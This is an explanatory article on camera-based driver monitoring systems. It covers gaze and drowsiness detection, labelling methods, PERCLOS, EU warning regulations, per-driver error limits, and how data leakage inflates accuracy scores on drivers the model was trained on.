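# Camera-based driver monitoring and drivers the model has never seen: generalisation, per-driver fine-tuning and safety assurance

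## How a camera-based driver monitor works

A driver monitor is an in-vehicle system that estimates the driver's state (where the driver is looking, what the driver is doing, or how drowsy the driver is) and warns the driver or informs other vehicle systems. Early production systems inferred tiredness from the car's motion or the driver's steering, without a view of the driver. Volvo's 2007 system used the car's position in its lane, and Mercedes-Benz's 2009 system used steering movements. *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025) reports that more sophisticated camera-based systems were in passenger cars by 2018. EU law now requires two warnings that a camera can supply. Advanced driver distraction warning (ADDW) is for a driver who looks away from the road too long, and driver drowsiness and attention warning (DDAW) is for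 a drowsy driver.

If a hand blocks a single-camera system's view of the driver's face, the system has no other angle from which to see it.

### From an infrared image to a warning

The camera often sits behind the steering wheel and records in infrared so that it also works at night. Small near-infrared lamps light the face without interfering with driving, because the driver cannot see their light (*Development of Low-Cost Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection System using Eye Centre Tracking*, 2026). In a simulator study by Halin, Deliège and colleagues, *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction* (2025), such a camera took 60 images a second. Software reduced each image to a few numbers: three angles for the orientation of the face, the opening of the eyes in millimetres, and two angles for gaze direction.

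A detector first finds the driver's face in the image and draws a box around it. Another model then places landmarks, which are points such as the corners of the eyes and the edges of the lids. The software uses these landmarks to calculate head pose (how far the head nods, turns and tilts) and eyelid opening, which some systems express as the eye aspect ratio, the ratio of the eye's height to its width. It estimates gaze separately from the eye region, because a driver can look down at a phone without moving their head. It then compares the gaze angles with the layout of the cabin to decide whether the driver is looking at the windscreen, a mirror or their own lap.

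Measurements of the face do not capture phones, cups or cigarettes, so these are detected instead by a classifier that takes in the image and gives a probability for each activity on a list. *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware* (Ahsani and Khalaj, 2025) uses 17 classes and an ordinary colour camera instead of an infrared one. The classes include texting with the left hand, drinking, reaching behind and closed eyes, as well as lookalikes such as touching one's hair or using the control panel. Without separate classes for the lookalikes, the classifier would tend to mistake them for the most similar dangerous activity.

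A single image is weak evidence because a blink looks the same as sleep in one frame, so monitors smooth over time before they warn. Ahsani and Khalaj's system issues an alert only if the probability of one class stays at 0.75 or above for 20 consecutive frames, about a second at 20 frames a second. A short cooldown then prevents repeat alerts. Requiring a sustained score reduces false alarms (warnings without a dangerous state) but causes some misses (dangerous states without a warning). One frame at 0.74 restarts the count, so a real phone call with a fluctuating score may never trigger the alert.

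For gaze, the smoothing can be a simple timer. Under the ADDW rules described by Deans and colleagues, the car must warn a driver who keeps looking down at the area in front of them after at most 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, and after at most 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. In some conditions, the warning may come up to 1.5 seconds later. It must combine a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both.

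### Learned parts and fixed rules

The face detector, the landmark model, the gaze model and the activity classifier are usually learned. Their behaviour depends on parameters, which are numbers set during training; Ahsani and Khalaj's classifier has about 15.8 million. The eyelid ratio, the borders of the gaze areas, the 0.75 threshold and the timers are fixed rules written by engineers. Drowsiness detection often combines learned models and fixed rules. In *InCarEmo* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a learned model places the landmarks, fixed formulas convert them into eye opening and the share of time the eyes are closed, and a small learned classifier classifies the driver as fatigued or not.

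An assessor can read a fixed rule and dispute its threshold, but most of the evidence about a learned part has to come from tests. Errors in the learned part also affect the fixed rules that use its output. If the landmark model places the upper eyelid too low, even a timer with a sensible threshold will count open eyes as closed.

Training sets the parameters. The developer supplies images with the right answers (the labels), and an algorithm repeatedly measures the error in the model's output and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The developer keeps some labelled images out of training, as a test set, to estimate how well the model will do on new ones. Ahsani and Khalaj had roughly 800,000 labelled images and used 80% for training, 10% for choosing between versions of the model and 10% for the test.

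Partway through its calculation, a model represents an image as an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers. Images in which the model detects similar content get similar embeddings. A small final layer, the classification head, turns the embedding into an answer such as "drinking".

Vision-language models learn from images paired with text to give a picture and a matching description similar embeddings. Such a model can classify a picture by comparing it with written descriptions, such as "a driver holding a phone" and "a driver with both hands on the wheel", and picking the closest. CLIP, from OpenAI, is the best-known example. Yang and colleagues use only CLIP's image encoder to detect distraction. It produces the embedding, and a head trained on labelled clips classifies the behaviour.

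Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on faces filmed in cars to recognise emotions. A developer can fine-tune all of a model's parameters or only some of them. Fine-tuning only the head, for instance, leaves the embeddings unchanged.

### Labelling the truth

Gaze direction, visible activity and drowsiness are separate tasks, and the most practical difference between them is how anyone finds out the right answer.

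To label gaze, researchers mostly tell people where to look. *What Do You See in Vehicle?* (2024) put numbered stickers around a car, asked 125 people to look at them, and recorded their faces with an infrared camera behind the wheel. In *Speak2Label* (2020), people said the number of each zone aloud as they looked at it, and the spoken number became the label. An assistant in the car checked the recordings and had people repeat any that did not match. It isn't safe to ask a driver in traffic to stare at the radio, so on the road someone has to work out the gaze zone from the video afterwards. For *Driver Gaze Zone Estimation using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), an expert did this with the help of two views that the model did not get, one from a second camera on the face and one from a camera facing out of the car. According to *A Review of Driver Gaze Estimation and Application in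 Gaze Behavior Understanding* (2023), instructed looks are fairly easy to collect but carry over poorly from a parked car to a moving one, while road data are realistic but hard to label correctly.

Even a correct gaze label doesn't show what the driver is thinking about. When the 29 drivers in Halin and colleagues' simulator study did mental arithmetic, the share of gaze on the centre of the road fell from 76.1% to 73.3%, with a standard deviation of nearly 13 percentage points. That shift is far too small to show whether an individual driver is mentally distracted.

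Activity is the easiest to label, since annotators can see a phone at the ear. Researchers often choose the label before filming. For *Synthetic Distracted Driving (SynDD2) dataset for analyzing distracted behaviors* (2022), people in a stationary car acted out each behaviour on instructions from a tablet. Yang and colleagues also filmed acted scenes in parked cars, then had three annotators label every clip independently. The annotators' agreement was 0.87 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

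Drowsiness is much harder to identify because a camera can record only signs of it, such as yawns and drooping lids, and somebody has to infer the state from them. *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness* (Abe, 2023) concludes that no single method measures sleepiness adequately. Using actors does not solve the problem. The people in Yang and colleagues' fatigue clips were trained in performing and may have been wide awake, so the labels describe a display of fatigue.

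The usual reference is the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS), on which people rate their own sleepiness from 1 to 9. Level 1 is wide awake, 5 is neither alert nor sleepy, 6 is some signs of sleepiness, 7 is sleepy but without effort to stay awake, 8 is sleepy with some effort to stay awake, and 9 is struggling not to nod off. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), a DDAW system must warn at a level equivalent to 8 and may warn at 7. In the validation tests, drivers give a rating about every five minutes, and each rating applies to the five minutes before it. With a camera recording 60 images a second, one rating covers 18,000 images. If a driver reports 7, then 8, then 6, and the system has given no warning, the manufacturer must exclude that test because the ratings are likely unreliable. Manufacturers may replace the KSS with brain-wave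 recordings, a measure of eye closure, or independent video ratings by at least three sleep experts, provided they show that the substitute is equivalent.

These methods do not agree well with one another. In the National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence's *Drowsiness Metrics and Thresholds* (2026), 61 normally rested drivers on real roads tended to rate themselves as drowsier than a researcher did at the same moment. The drivers' own ratings had hit rates of 64% to 74% and false-alarm rates of 22% to 32% when checked against other indices of drowsiness.

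Observers' ratings of drowsiness are also imprecise. *Streamlining Drowsiness Assessment* (Soccolich, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure in which three trained raters watch a minute of video and each rate the driver's drowsiness from 0 to 100. If the scores lie within 30 points of each other, their average becomes the label. Scores of 35, 50 and 65 would pass, although on that scale they mean slightly, moderately and very drowsy. So when a drowsiness monitor's output differs from the label, the label may be wrong.

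### PERCLOS

PERCLOS (percentage of eyelid closure) is the share of time the eyes are nearly closed, most often defined as at least 80% closed. It captures slow, drooping closures, and many versions leave out ordinary blinks.

Suppose someone codes one minute of video in tenths of a second, which gives 600 steps. The driver blinks 15 times for two steps each (30 steps), and the driver's eyes also fall shut six times for a full second each (60 steps). Soccolich and colleagues exclude closures of one or two steps as blinks, so PERCLOS is 60/600, or 10%. They class a driver as fatigued above 12%, so this driver does not qualify. If blinks were included, PERCLOS would be 90/600, or 15%, and the driver would be classed as fatigued.

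The result therefore depends on the definition, which varies between studies. Abe found studies that sampled the eyes from 2 to 120 times a second and set the upper limit for a blink at 250, 400 or 500 milliseconds. *Evaluation of a Fatigue Detector Using Eye Closure-Associated Indicators* uses a threshold of 75% pupil coverage, give or take 5 percentage points, because the angle of the face to the camera makes the exact coverage hard to measure. The result also depends on the length of the window. Soccolich and colleagues classed 80 stretches of normal truck driving as fatigued on three minutes of video, but 25 of them fell below the fatigue threshold on the last minute alone.

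PERCLOS gained acceptance through laboratory research. The Federal Highway Administration's October 1998 brief, *PERCLOS*, reports on 14 men who stayed awake for 42 hours and took a 20-minute reaction test every two hours. For the ten men whose video was usable, the correlation between PERCLOS and the number of lapses in each test ranged from 0.67 to 0.97. PERCLOS tracked lapses better than the men's own sleepiness ratings did. The correlation was weaker from minute to minute than over 20 minutes, which is a drawback for a device that has to warn drivers in time. Later studies mostly confirm that PERCLOS rises with sleep loss, but Abe lists exceptions, including moderate drowsiness and older adults.

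### Counting the errors

Take 1,000 one-minute stretches of driving, with a trusted label for each. The counts are invented.

| | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous state | 40 | 10 (misses) |
| No dangerous state | 20 (false alarms) | 930 |

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous states that trigger a warning, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of warnings that are correct, here 40 out of 60, or 67%. Accuracy is a poor guide when dangerous states are rare. This monitor is 97% accurate, but one that never gave a warning would be 95% accurate on the same data.

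Precision also depends on how rare danger is. If only 5 of the 1,000 stretches were dangerous and the monitor detected danger and raised false alarms at the same rates as before, it would catch 4 of them and give about 21 false alarms, and precision would drop to 16%. A monitor will therefore show higher precision on a test drive full of staged distractions than in ordinary commuting.

Deans and colleagues want test protocols to report both kinds of error, because drivers who get too many false warnings may lose confidence in the system and switch it off. Their report wrongly treats "precision" and "false positive rate" as the same thing. The false positive rate is the share of safe stretches that trigger a warning, here 20 out of 950, or about 2%. A supplier could truthfully quote that 2% even though one in three of the monitor's warnings is false.

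## Why the monitor must work for whoever is driving

The safety argument for a driver monitor is that distraction and drowsiness cause many crashes and a timely warning prevents some of them. This argument is about drivers in general, but a particular driver benefits only if the monitor can detect distraction and drowsiness from that driver's face. A good average over many drivers can hide a failure on one of them.

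### How many crashes involve a distracted or drowsy driver

The explanatory text of the European Commission's *COMMISSION DELEGATED REGULATION (EU) …/... of 13.7.2023* (2023), which set out the ADDW rules, estimates that distraction causes 10% to 30% of crashes in Europe. That estimate covers all road users, so it may include distracted pedestrians and cyclists. For the United States, the same text cites an estimate that driver distraction may contribute to 16% of fatal collisions and 22% of all collisions. In its drowsiness rules, the Commission calls fatigue a factor in 10% to 25% of EU road crashes. Adding the shares for distraction and fatigue would overstate the total, because a tired driver can also be looking at a phone.

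Official counts of distracted and drowsy driving are probably too low, because investigators rarely have direct evidence of what a driver was doing just before a crash. *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025) gives the official US estimates for 2023 as 3,275 deaths in crashes involving distraction and 633 in crashes involving a drowsy driver. It also cites research that puts the true figures at about three times and nine times the official ones, or about 16,000 deaths together. About 41,000 people died on US roads that year, based on the alcohol statistics in *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Crashes involving distraction or drowsiness therefore account for about 9% of deaths on the official count and nearly 40% on the adjusted one.

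Some distraction figures may also be too high. Cox and colleagues cite a large study of everyday driving that found observable distraction in nearly 52% of ordinary stretches and observable drowsiness in less than 2%. If drivers are distracted half the time, many of those who crash will have been distracted even where it made no difference. This is less of a problem for drowsiness because it is so rare in ordinary driving. If drowsiness is present in 2% of driving and 10% of crashes, the odds of a crash are about five times higher when the driver is drowsy. This is only a rough estimate because it combines American driving data with the lowest European crash share, but it suggests that a drowsiness warning matters a great deal when a driver needs one, even though most drivers seldom will.

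### What is known about the effect of warnings

The most direct evidence of benefit would be fewer crashes per kilometre in cars with a monitor than in otherwise identical cars without one. Such comparisons are hard to do well. For example, Subaru's DriverFocus, an infrared camera system that monitors drivers for distraction and drowsiness, was standard on some versions of a model and optional on others, and people who buy the better-equipped version may also drive differently.

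ERTICO's *Safer cars, safer roads* reports a European Commission estimate that the EU's vehicle safety rules could save more than 25,000 lives by 2038. The estimate covers the full package, including emergency braking for pedestrians and cyclists, so it doesn't show how many of those lives driver monitoring would save.

Cox and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) surveyed owners about DriverFocus instead. Subaru emailed 200,000 owners in September 2024, and 3,475 completed the survey. 87% said they drove with the monitor on during most or all trips, and 70% wanted it on their next car. Among those who used it at least occasionally, 64% agreed that it encouraged them to drive better and 43% that they looked away from the road less.

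In the same group, 19% believed that an alert had helped them avoid a crash. The survey cannot show how many crashes the alerts prevented, because a driver who hears a beep, looks up and sees brake lights cannot know whether they would have looked up in time without it. The sample is also unusual, since only 1.7% of the invited owners took part and 69% of those were over 60. Cox and colleagues point out that older people drive distracted or drowsy less often, so they may get fewer alerts and like the system more than other drivers would. The survey is still good evidence that many owners will tolerate a monitor.

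The evidence on misses is weaker still, because a driver who is absorbed in a phone or nodding off is unlikely to notice that an alert failed to come. Only 9% of users recalled a time when they could have had an alert and did not, which Cox and colleagues take as a sign that misses are rare.

### Warning a driver and checking a supervisor

When a person is driving, the monitor is a backstop. If it misses a long look at a phone, the driver is roughly as safe as in a car without a monitor. They may be somewhat less safe if they have come to rely on the warnings and take risks they would otherwise avoid.

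Under partial automation, the car steers and controls its own speed while a person watches the road and takes over when the car makes a mistake. Safety then depends on that person paying attention, which the monitor checks. If the monitor misses a lapse, the car can keep driving with nobody watching the road. Other signs of tiredness, such as coarse steering and wandering within the lane, reveal little about the driver when the car does the steering.

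The European Commission's *ANNEXES to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/* (2023) allow the ADDW system to switch itself off while an assistance system is steering and controlling speed, provided that the assistance system contains "an appropriate driver monitoring system". The annexes do not define "appropriate". Cox and colleagues report that camera-based monitors in the United States usually work only during partial automation, although people also get distracted and tired when they drive without it.

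False alarms cause harm more slowly. In the Subaru survey, 43% of drivers who had received a distraction alert felt that they had not been distracted on most or all of those occasions. Many of them were probably wrong. The most common activity during a disputed alert was changing lanes (52%), and DriverFocus turns its distraction alerts off when the indicator is on, so Cox and colleagues suspect that these drivers had not signalled. Another 37% were adjusting or looking at the navigation, radio or climate controls, which takes the eyes off the road. Other complaints seem to reflect real errors by the system. Of 595 drivers who were rarely or never looking away when they got alerts, 31% had been shifting in their seat, 13% had been touching their face or head, and 9% mentioned glasses or sunglasses.

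Drivers may turn the monitor off whether or not their complaints about it are justified. About 4% of owners with a driver profile had turned it off in that profile, and their main reasons were too many alerts (41%) and annoyance (40%). DriverFocus recognises registered drivers by their faces and restores their settings, so once a driver switches it off, it stays off on later trips. Cox and colleagues note that the people who get the most alerts may be the ones who would benefit most. They suggest starting with a vibration and using sound only after repeated lapses or when the driver seems to be asleep.

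Distrust can be harmful even if the driver leaves the monitor on. Of the drivers who had received a drowsiness alert, 81% had received one when they did not feel drowsy, and 12% had received one when they were about to fall asleep. A driver who has received an alert without feeling drowsy has some reason to ignore the next one, even if it is correct.

A person supervising partial automation may learn to ignore warnings in the same way and then react too slowly to a real request to take over. They may also stop using the automation or look for a way to fool the monitor. A false alarm does more harm if the car responds by withdrawing its assistance or slowing down, because this disrupts a drive in which nothing was wrong. NHTSA has a similar concern that stopping a drunk driver's car in its lane could create a new hazard.

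### What the law requires

The two warnings that EU law requires rest on different signals.

| | DDAW (drowsiness) | ADDW (distraction) |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 6 July 2022 | 7 July 2024 for new vehicle types, 7 July 2026 for all new vehicles |
| Main signal | Steering and lane position | Direction of gaze |
| Switches on | Above 70 km/h | Above 20 km/h |
| Must warn | At a drowsiness level equivalent to 8 on the Karolinska scale | After a downward look of at most 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or 6 seconds at 20 km/h or more |
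| Driver's control | Can mute the warnings but not turn the system off | Can turn off the warnings, the system or both, as the manufacturer chooses |

The European Commission defines DDAW as a system that assesses the driver's alertness by analysing vehicle systems. Its rules recommend tracking how the driver steers or how the car moves within its lane, and manufacturers may add other measures, including physiological ones. A car can therefore comply without a camera on the driver's face. ADDW has to follow the driver's gaze, which in practice requires a camera.

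The European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026) confirms that all new passenger cars and vans must now have ADDW, with some exceptions. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) gives makers of small-series cars and special-purpose vehicles two more years, and exempts small-series cars with very low driver's seats altogether. The rules are also spreading beyond the EU. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026), a UN body adopted a regulation based on the EU's version in March 2026, by 35 votes to none.

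The ADDW time limits apply only to a region of the cabin more than 30 degrees below the driver's eye level, which includes the lap, the footwells and much of the centre console. By default, this region excludes the windscreen and windows, with a margin around them, and anything more than 55 degrees to either side, so the system need not warn a driver who stares at a billboard or turns to face someone in the back seat. The time limits are also generous. A car covers 49 metres in 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h and 126 metres at 130 km/h, and the rules allow another 1.5 seconds in some conditions. Cox and colleagues cite research suggesting that even useful scans of the surroundings protect against crashes only if the driver's eyes return to the road ahead within two seconds.

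The European Commission chose these limits because it considered them realistic for an immature technology and a wide variety of drivers. It plans further requirements by July 2027, covering repeated short glances, mental distraction and turning to look behind. A monitor can meet the law and still allow dangerous behaviour, so a developer should not treat the legal limits as a safety target.

The United States has taken a different approach, and its rule is overdue. A November 2021 law gave the government three years to require that new passenger cars detect impaired drivers without any action by the driver and prevent or limit their driving. The law allows detection through driving performance, blood alcohol or both, so it doesn't require a camera. NHTSA published an advance notice in January 2024 but has not yet proposed a rule. In February 2026, it told Congress that it knew of no technology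 accurate enough and gave no date for a rule.

Congress is divided over the rule. Molina's *Killswitch Engage* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 in January against blocking its funding. In June, a House committee approved a spending bill that would block it, according to *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving 'Kill Switch'* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2026) objected that the bill would merely allow the transportation secretary to study the technology. There was still no regulation when Fix (2026) reviewed the plan on 24 October 2026 in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*, a critical column for the conservative outlet Blaze Media.

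NHTSA's main worry is errors, and its figures show why a system that can stop a car has to be extremely accurate. Americans make about 227 billion car trips a year, and about 127 million of them involve a driver impaired by alcohol. A detector that is right 99.9% of the time for sober and impaired drivers alike would stop nearly all of the 127 million impaired trips, but also 0.1% of the sober ones, or about 227 million. Nearly two out of three stopped trips would have a sober driver. NHTSA gives a lower figure for this accuracy, "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, but doesn't show its calculation.

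Even that total doesn't show how the errors are distributed across drivers. One wrongful stop in a thousand trips might be tolerable if the stops were spread evenly. If the same total falls on a small group whose faces or habits the detector misreads, those people cannot depend on their cars.

### Why an average is not enough

Suppose a supplier reports a mean sensitivity of 95% over 20 test drivers. The monitor may catch 95% of dangerous states for every driver, or it may catch all of them for 19 drivers and none for the twentieth. Both cases give the same mean, so you can't tell from the mean alone whether the monitor fails completely for one driver.

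With the first monitor, each driver has a 5% chance of a miss each time. If the misses are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, so someone who keeps looking down at a phone will soon hear a warning. With the second monitor, the twentieth driver never hears one. That driver may not find out that the monitor is failing, because it can be silent both when it cannot detect the face and when it detects no distraction. The European Commission requires manufacturers to tell drivers about conditions in which the ADDW system cannot detect enough of the face, but written information is sufficient, so the driver may get only a note in the owner's manual.

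An average false-alarm rate can hide differences between drivers in the same way. If the 20 drivers each drive for ten hours and the average is one false alarm per ten hours, there are 20 false alarms in total. Each driver might get one, or a single driver might get all 20, which is two per hour. Someone who drives an hour a day would get 3 false alarms a month in the first case and 60 in the second. In the Subaru survey, 28% of users reported "10 or more" distraction alerts in 30 days, the highest answer available. That count includes justified alerts, and some users were no doubt distracted more often than others, so the survey cannot show how unevenly false alarms are spread across drivers.

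The driver with 60 false alarms a month will probably switch the monitor off, after which it detects nothing. A test that keeps the monitor running throughout will not reveal this, and may record excellent sensitivity for that driver.

The EU's drowsiness test accepts either of two statistics, which can give opposite results for the same system. A DDAW system passes if its average sensitivity is above 40%, or if its results imply, by the European Commission's reading, that 95% of participants have a sensitivity above 20%. A system that caught every drowsy episode for 9 drivers out of 20 and none for the other 11 would average 45%, so it would pass on the first criterion despite being useless to more than half of the drivers. It would fail the second, which the Commission prefers because it wants the system to work equally well for everyone. The second criterion still sets a low floor and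 allows one driver in 20 to fall below it. The failure in the earlier example lies in that group.

What a developer needs to prove is a limit on errors for each driver. Let mᵢ be the share of driver i's dangerous states that the monitor misses, and fᵢ the number of false alarms per hour for that driver. The claim is that, in the stated conditions of use,

mᵢ ≤ M and fᵢ ≤ F for every intended driver i,

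where M and F are limits fixed before testing. With M at 10% and F at one false alarm per five hours, a monitor that misses 5% of dangerous states and gives one false alarm per ten hours for every driver would pass. Either of the uneven monitors above would fail because of one person.

Both limits must hold for the same driver with the same settings. Otherwise a developer could stop the false alarms by raising the warning threshold until the monitor missed most of that driver's dangerous states.

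The right values of F and M depend on the use. If a person is driving and can turn the warnings off, F needs to be low enough that they leave them on. Partial automation needs a stricter M, since the car depends on someone watching the road. The same driver can also look different from day to day. Only 40% of the Subaru owners agreed that DriverFocus works well with items such as sunglasses, scarves and hats. A limit that holds for a driver's bare face may not hold once they put on dark glasses.

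No developer can test every future driver. The evidence can at best show that only a very small share of drivers fall beyond the limits, and the developer then has to explain what the car does for them. Reporting separate results for women, people over 60 or people who wear glasses helps to find weaknesses, but each result is still an average and can hide a driver for whom the monitor does not work at all.

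## Measuring performance on drivers the model has never seen

The limits on misses and false alarms must hold for people who first drive the car after training has ended. A test can reproduce that situation only if it uses unseen drivers, meaning people whose images were not used to train or tune the model. Many published accuracy figures come from tests that include drivers from the training or tuning data, and these figures tend to be too high.

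### How test images leak into training

Data leakage occurs when information from the test set reaches the model during training. In driver monitoring, a common cause is splitting video frames at random. Suppose a camera records 30 frames a second, and each frame has an 80% chance of going into the training set and a 20% chance of going into the test set. For any test frame, the chance that the frames just before and after it are both in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The other 96% of test frames have a near-copy in the training set, taken a thirtieth of a second earlier or later. A model can do well on this test by memorising training frames, without learning anything about distraction that applies to other drivers.

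Keeping fewer frames helps only a little. The State Farm dataset, which the American insurer released for a 2016 competition, has 22,424 labelled images of 26 drivers in ten activities, or about 86 images for each driver and activity. After a random 80/20 split, a typical test image has about 69 training images of the same driver doing the same activity.

Near-copies of training data in the test set can greatly inflate a score even when no new driver is involved. *TEMPEST* (2026) concerns software that identifies who is driving, so the same people have to appear in both training and test. One model identified drivers with 99.89% accuracy under a random split, but only 33.35% when the test data came from a later period than the training data. A better model fell from 99.99% to 91.21%. The two models therefore scored almost the same under the random split, but differed by about 58 percentage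 points on the later data.

Splitting each recording by time removes most near-copies but leaves the same person in both the training and test sets. In *Driver Gaze Zone Estimation using Convolutional Neural Networks*, a network trained on the earlier part of each drive and tested on the last part chose the right gaze zone 98.7% of the time. Accuracy was 82.5% on drivers who were not in the training set, which the paper attributes to the network learning features specific to the training drivers.

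For *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people at a carmaker, from one team working on the cabin and one on the view outside. All six who built datasets or models had encountered leakage, either at work or in personal and academic projects. One had pooled images from several vehicles and split them at random. Several now compare images automatically to check for leakage, for instance by using CLIP embeddings to find very similar images in the training and test sets. This finds near-copies but may miss the same person in different clothes and another car. Ruling that out requires a reliable record of who appears in each recording.

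### Splitting by driver

In a driver-disjoint split, no driver appears in both the training set and the test set. A developer with data from 36 drivers could proceed as follows.

1. Give each person one code, and file every recording of that person under it, including recordings from other days, cars and datasets.
2. Lock away six drivers for a final test, and divide the other 30 into five groups of six.
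3. Hold back one group for testing. Of the remaining 24 drivers, use 20 for training and four for tuning, which includes setting the warning threshold and deciding when to stop training.
4. Repeat this with each of the five groups, until all 30 drivers have a score from a model trained and tuned without them.
5. Train the final model, and test it once on the six locked-away drivers.

Steps 3 and 4 are leave-N-drivers-out testing with N equal to six. A smaller N leaves more drivers for training but requires more rounds.

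The split between training and test drivers has to come before any other processing. Developers often enlarge a training set with rotated or brightened copies of its images, and if they make the copies before splitting, a copy of a test image can end up in the training set. The averages used to standardise the images should also come from the training drivers alone.

Tuning needs a separate group of drivers, because choosing the version that scores best on the test drivers fits the model to them. The gaze study compared 16 combinations of network and image crop on the same three unseen drivers, so its best result, 95.18%, is probably slightly too high. Ahsani and Khalaj kept their test drivers out of training and tuning, but they do not report using different drivers for those two stages. If the drivers overlap, the developer may choose a model that does well on drivers it was trained on.

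A subtler case is *MultiMental-IAS*, a simulator study of six mental states in 23 people. In each round, Gül, Singh and Naik (2026) held back three training drivers to decide which version of the model to keep. But they chose other training settings using recordings from all 23 people, including those later used as unseen drivers. The effect is probably small because they tried only a handful of settings, but it shows how easily test drivers can influence a model even under a careful protocol.

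The locked-away group is necessary for two reasons. First, leave-N-drivers-out testing evaluates five models, none of which goes into the car. Second, a developer who changes the design after looking at the results has let all 30 drivers influence it. One of the engineers whom Babu and colleagues interviewed said that constantly re-splitting the data had caused leakage and left no valid test set. Another recommended an evaluation set that nobody may alter.

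Missing driver codes make it hard to test a model on unseen drivers, and clustering images by appearance is a poor substitute for the codes. *C-DIRA* (2025) states that the State Farm dataset has no driver codes, although a 2020 study separated the drivers using codes in the dataset's label file. *C-DIRA* sorts the images into 30 clusters by visual similarity and holds out one cluster at a time. A change in posture or light may split one person's images across several clusters, so a held-out cluster may contain no unseen drivers.

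The results should list every driver's misses and false alarms and identify the driver with the worst results by code. *Zero-Shot Distracted Driver Detection via Vision Language Models with Double Decoupling* (2026) breaks down the results of an existing CLIP-based detector by driver. The detector was right 66.5% of the time on one dataset, but its errors depended strongly on who was driving, and it classed several of driver Val13's distractions as safe driving. With the driver's code, an engineer can look at Val13's images and try to find out why.

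Each score should also be reported with the number of events behind it, because the worst score among many drivers can be low by chance. Suppose the monitor truly catches 95% of dangerous states for each of 20 drivers, and the test includes 20 such states per driver. There is a nearly 80% chance that the monitor will miss three or more states for at least one driver, giving that driver a measured sensitivity of 85% or less.

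### What happened when researchers changed the split

In *Keep Your AI-es on the Road*, Mofid, Bayrooti and Ravi (2020) first split the State Farm images at random, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. They found the results "too good" and dropped the split without publishing the score. They then tested on five of the 26 drivers, chosen at random, and trained on the other 21. Their basic model reached an F1 score of 0.577, and their best version reached 0.662. F1 combines precision and sensitivity into one number from 0 to 1, which is high only when both are high.

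Without the random-split score, nobody can calculate how much performance dropped on unseen drivers. The scores may also be low because Mofid and colleagues trained only the last layers of a network built for general images, which may have limited its performance on any driver, seen or unseen. The five drivers were also drawn only once, so they could have been unusually hard or easy.

In *Real-Time Driver State Monitoring Using a CNN Based Spatio-Temporal Approach*, Kose, Kopuklu and colleagues (2019) tested their model on both familiar and unseen drivers, using another dataset of 31 drivers and ten activities. The dataset's own split put a random quarter or so of the images from each video into the test set, and on that split the model was 99.10% accurate. They then ran five rounds, each holding out six randomly chosen drivers. Average accuracy was 92.67% with the same number of frames,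 and 96.77% with more frames and added information about movement.

The two tests differ in more than their drivers. The random-split test used 4,331 short sets of frames, while each of the five rounds used about 60 whole videos, so one wrong video changed a round's result by nearly two percentage points. Each round tested six drivers, so the five rounds covered at most 30 of the 31 drivers. On the random split, the model missed 6 of 3,409 distracted samples when it only had to tell distracted from safe driving. This is the study's most reassuring safety figure, but the study gives no equivalent for unseen drivers.

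*Enhancing Cross-Dataset Performance of Distracted Driving Detection With Score-Softmax Classifier* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that another team lost about 20% in accuracy after re-splitting the same dataset by driver. Since one team lost roughly six points and another about 20 with the same people in the data, the size of the loss depends on the model and the test procedure as well as on the drivers.

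*Rethinking the Evaluation of Driver Behavior Analysis Approaches* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest comparison. They tested several leading methods on the State Farm data and on data from the AI City Challenge, a computer-vision competition, using different splits and performance measures. Both the split and the measure significantly affected the results. They recommend leave-N-drivers-out testing and criticise many papers for not describing their split, which sometimes leads to inflated accuracy.

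The networks in these studies date from 2018 to 2020, so their scores are a poor guide to how a current model would perform. The flawed test is still in use, however. *C-DIRA* uses a random split of the State Farm images for its main comparison, in which a small standard network is 99.5% accurate. A reader who knew only that figure would think the problem was solved. The unseen-driver gap is the difference between a model's score on new images of its training drivers and its score on unseen drivers. Comparing the 99.5% with the F1 of 0.577 from Mofid and colleagues doesn't measure this gap, because they used a very different network.

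Recent studies that report scores for both seen and unseen drivers mostly rely on signals other than camera video. Gül and colleagues combined data on the car's movement with brain-wave and pulse signals. Their model had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) of 0.758 on seen drivers and 0.485 on unseen ones. Video alone scored 30.8% on unseen drivers, against about 17% for guessing, but the team had shrunk the images to 48 by 48 pixels and the camera showed the whole seat, so the model could hardly have detected the driver's eyelids. In *Human Centered Non Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals* (2026), models built for one person from bodily signals were more than 87% accurate, while a model trained on three people was 45.23% accurate on a fourth, but the comparison included only those four people.

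Gül and colleagues tested seen drivers on the last 15% of the same recordings that supplied the training data. Each recording has a single label, such as "stressed", so a model can score well by recognising the recording. Part of the fall from 0.758 to 0.485 may therefore come from the change of recording, which would also affect a familiar driver filmed on another day.

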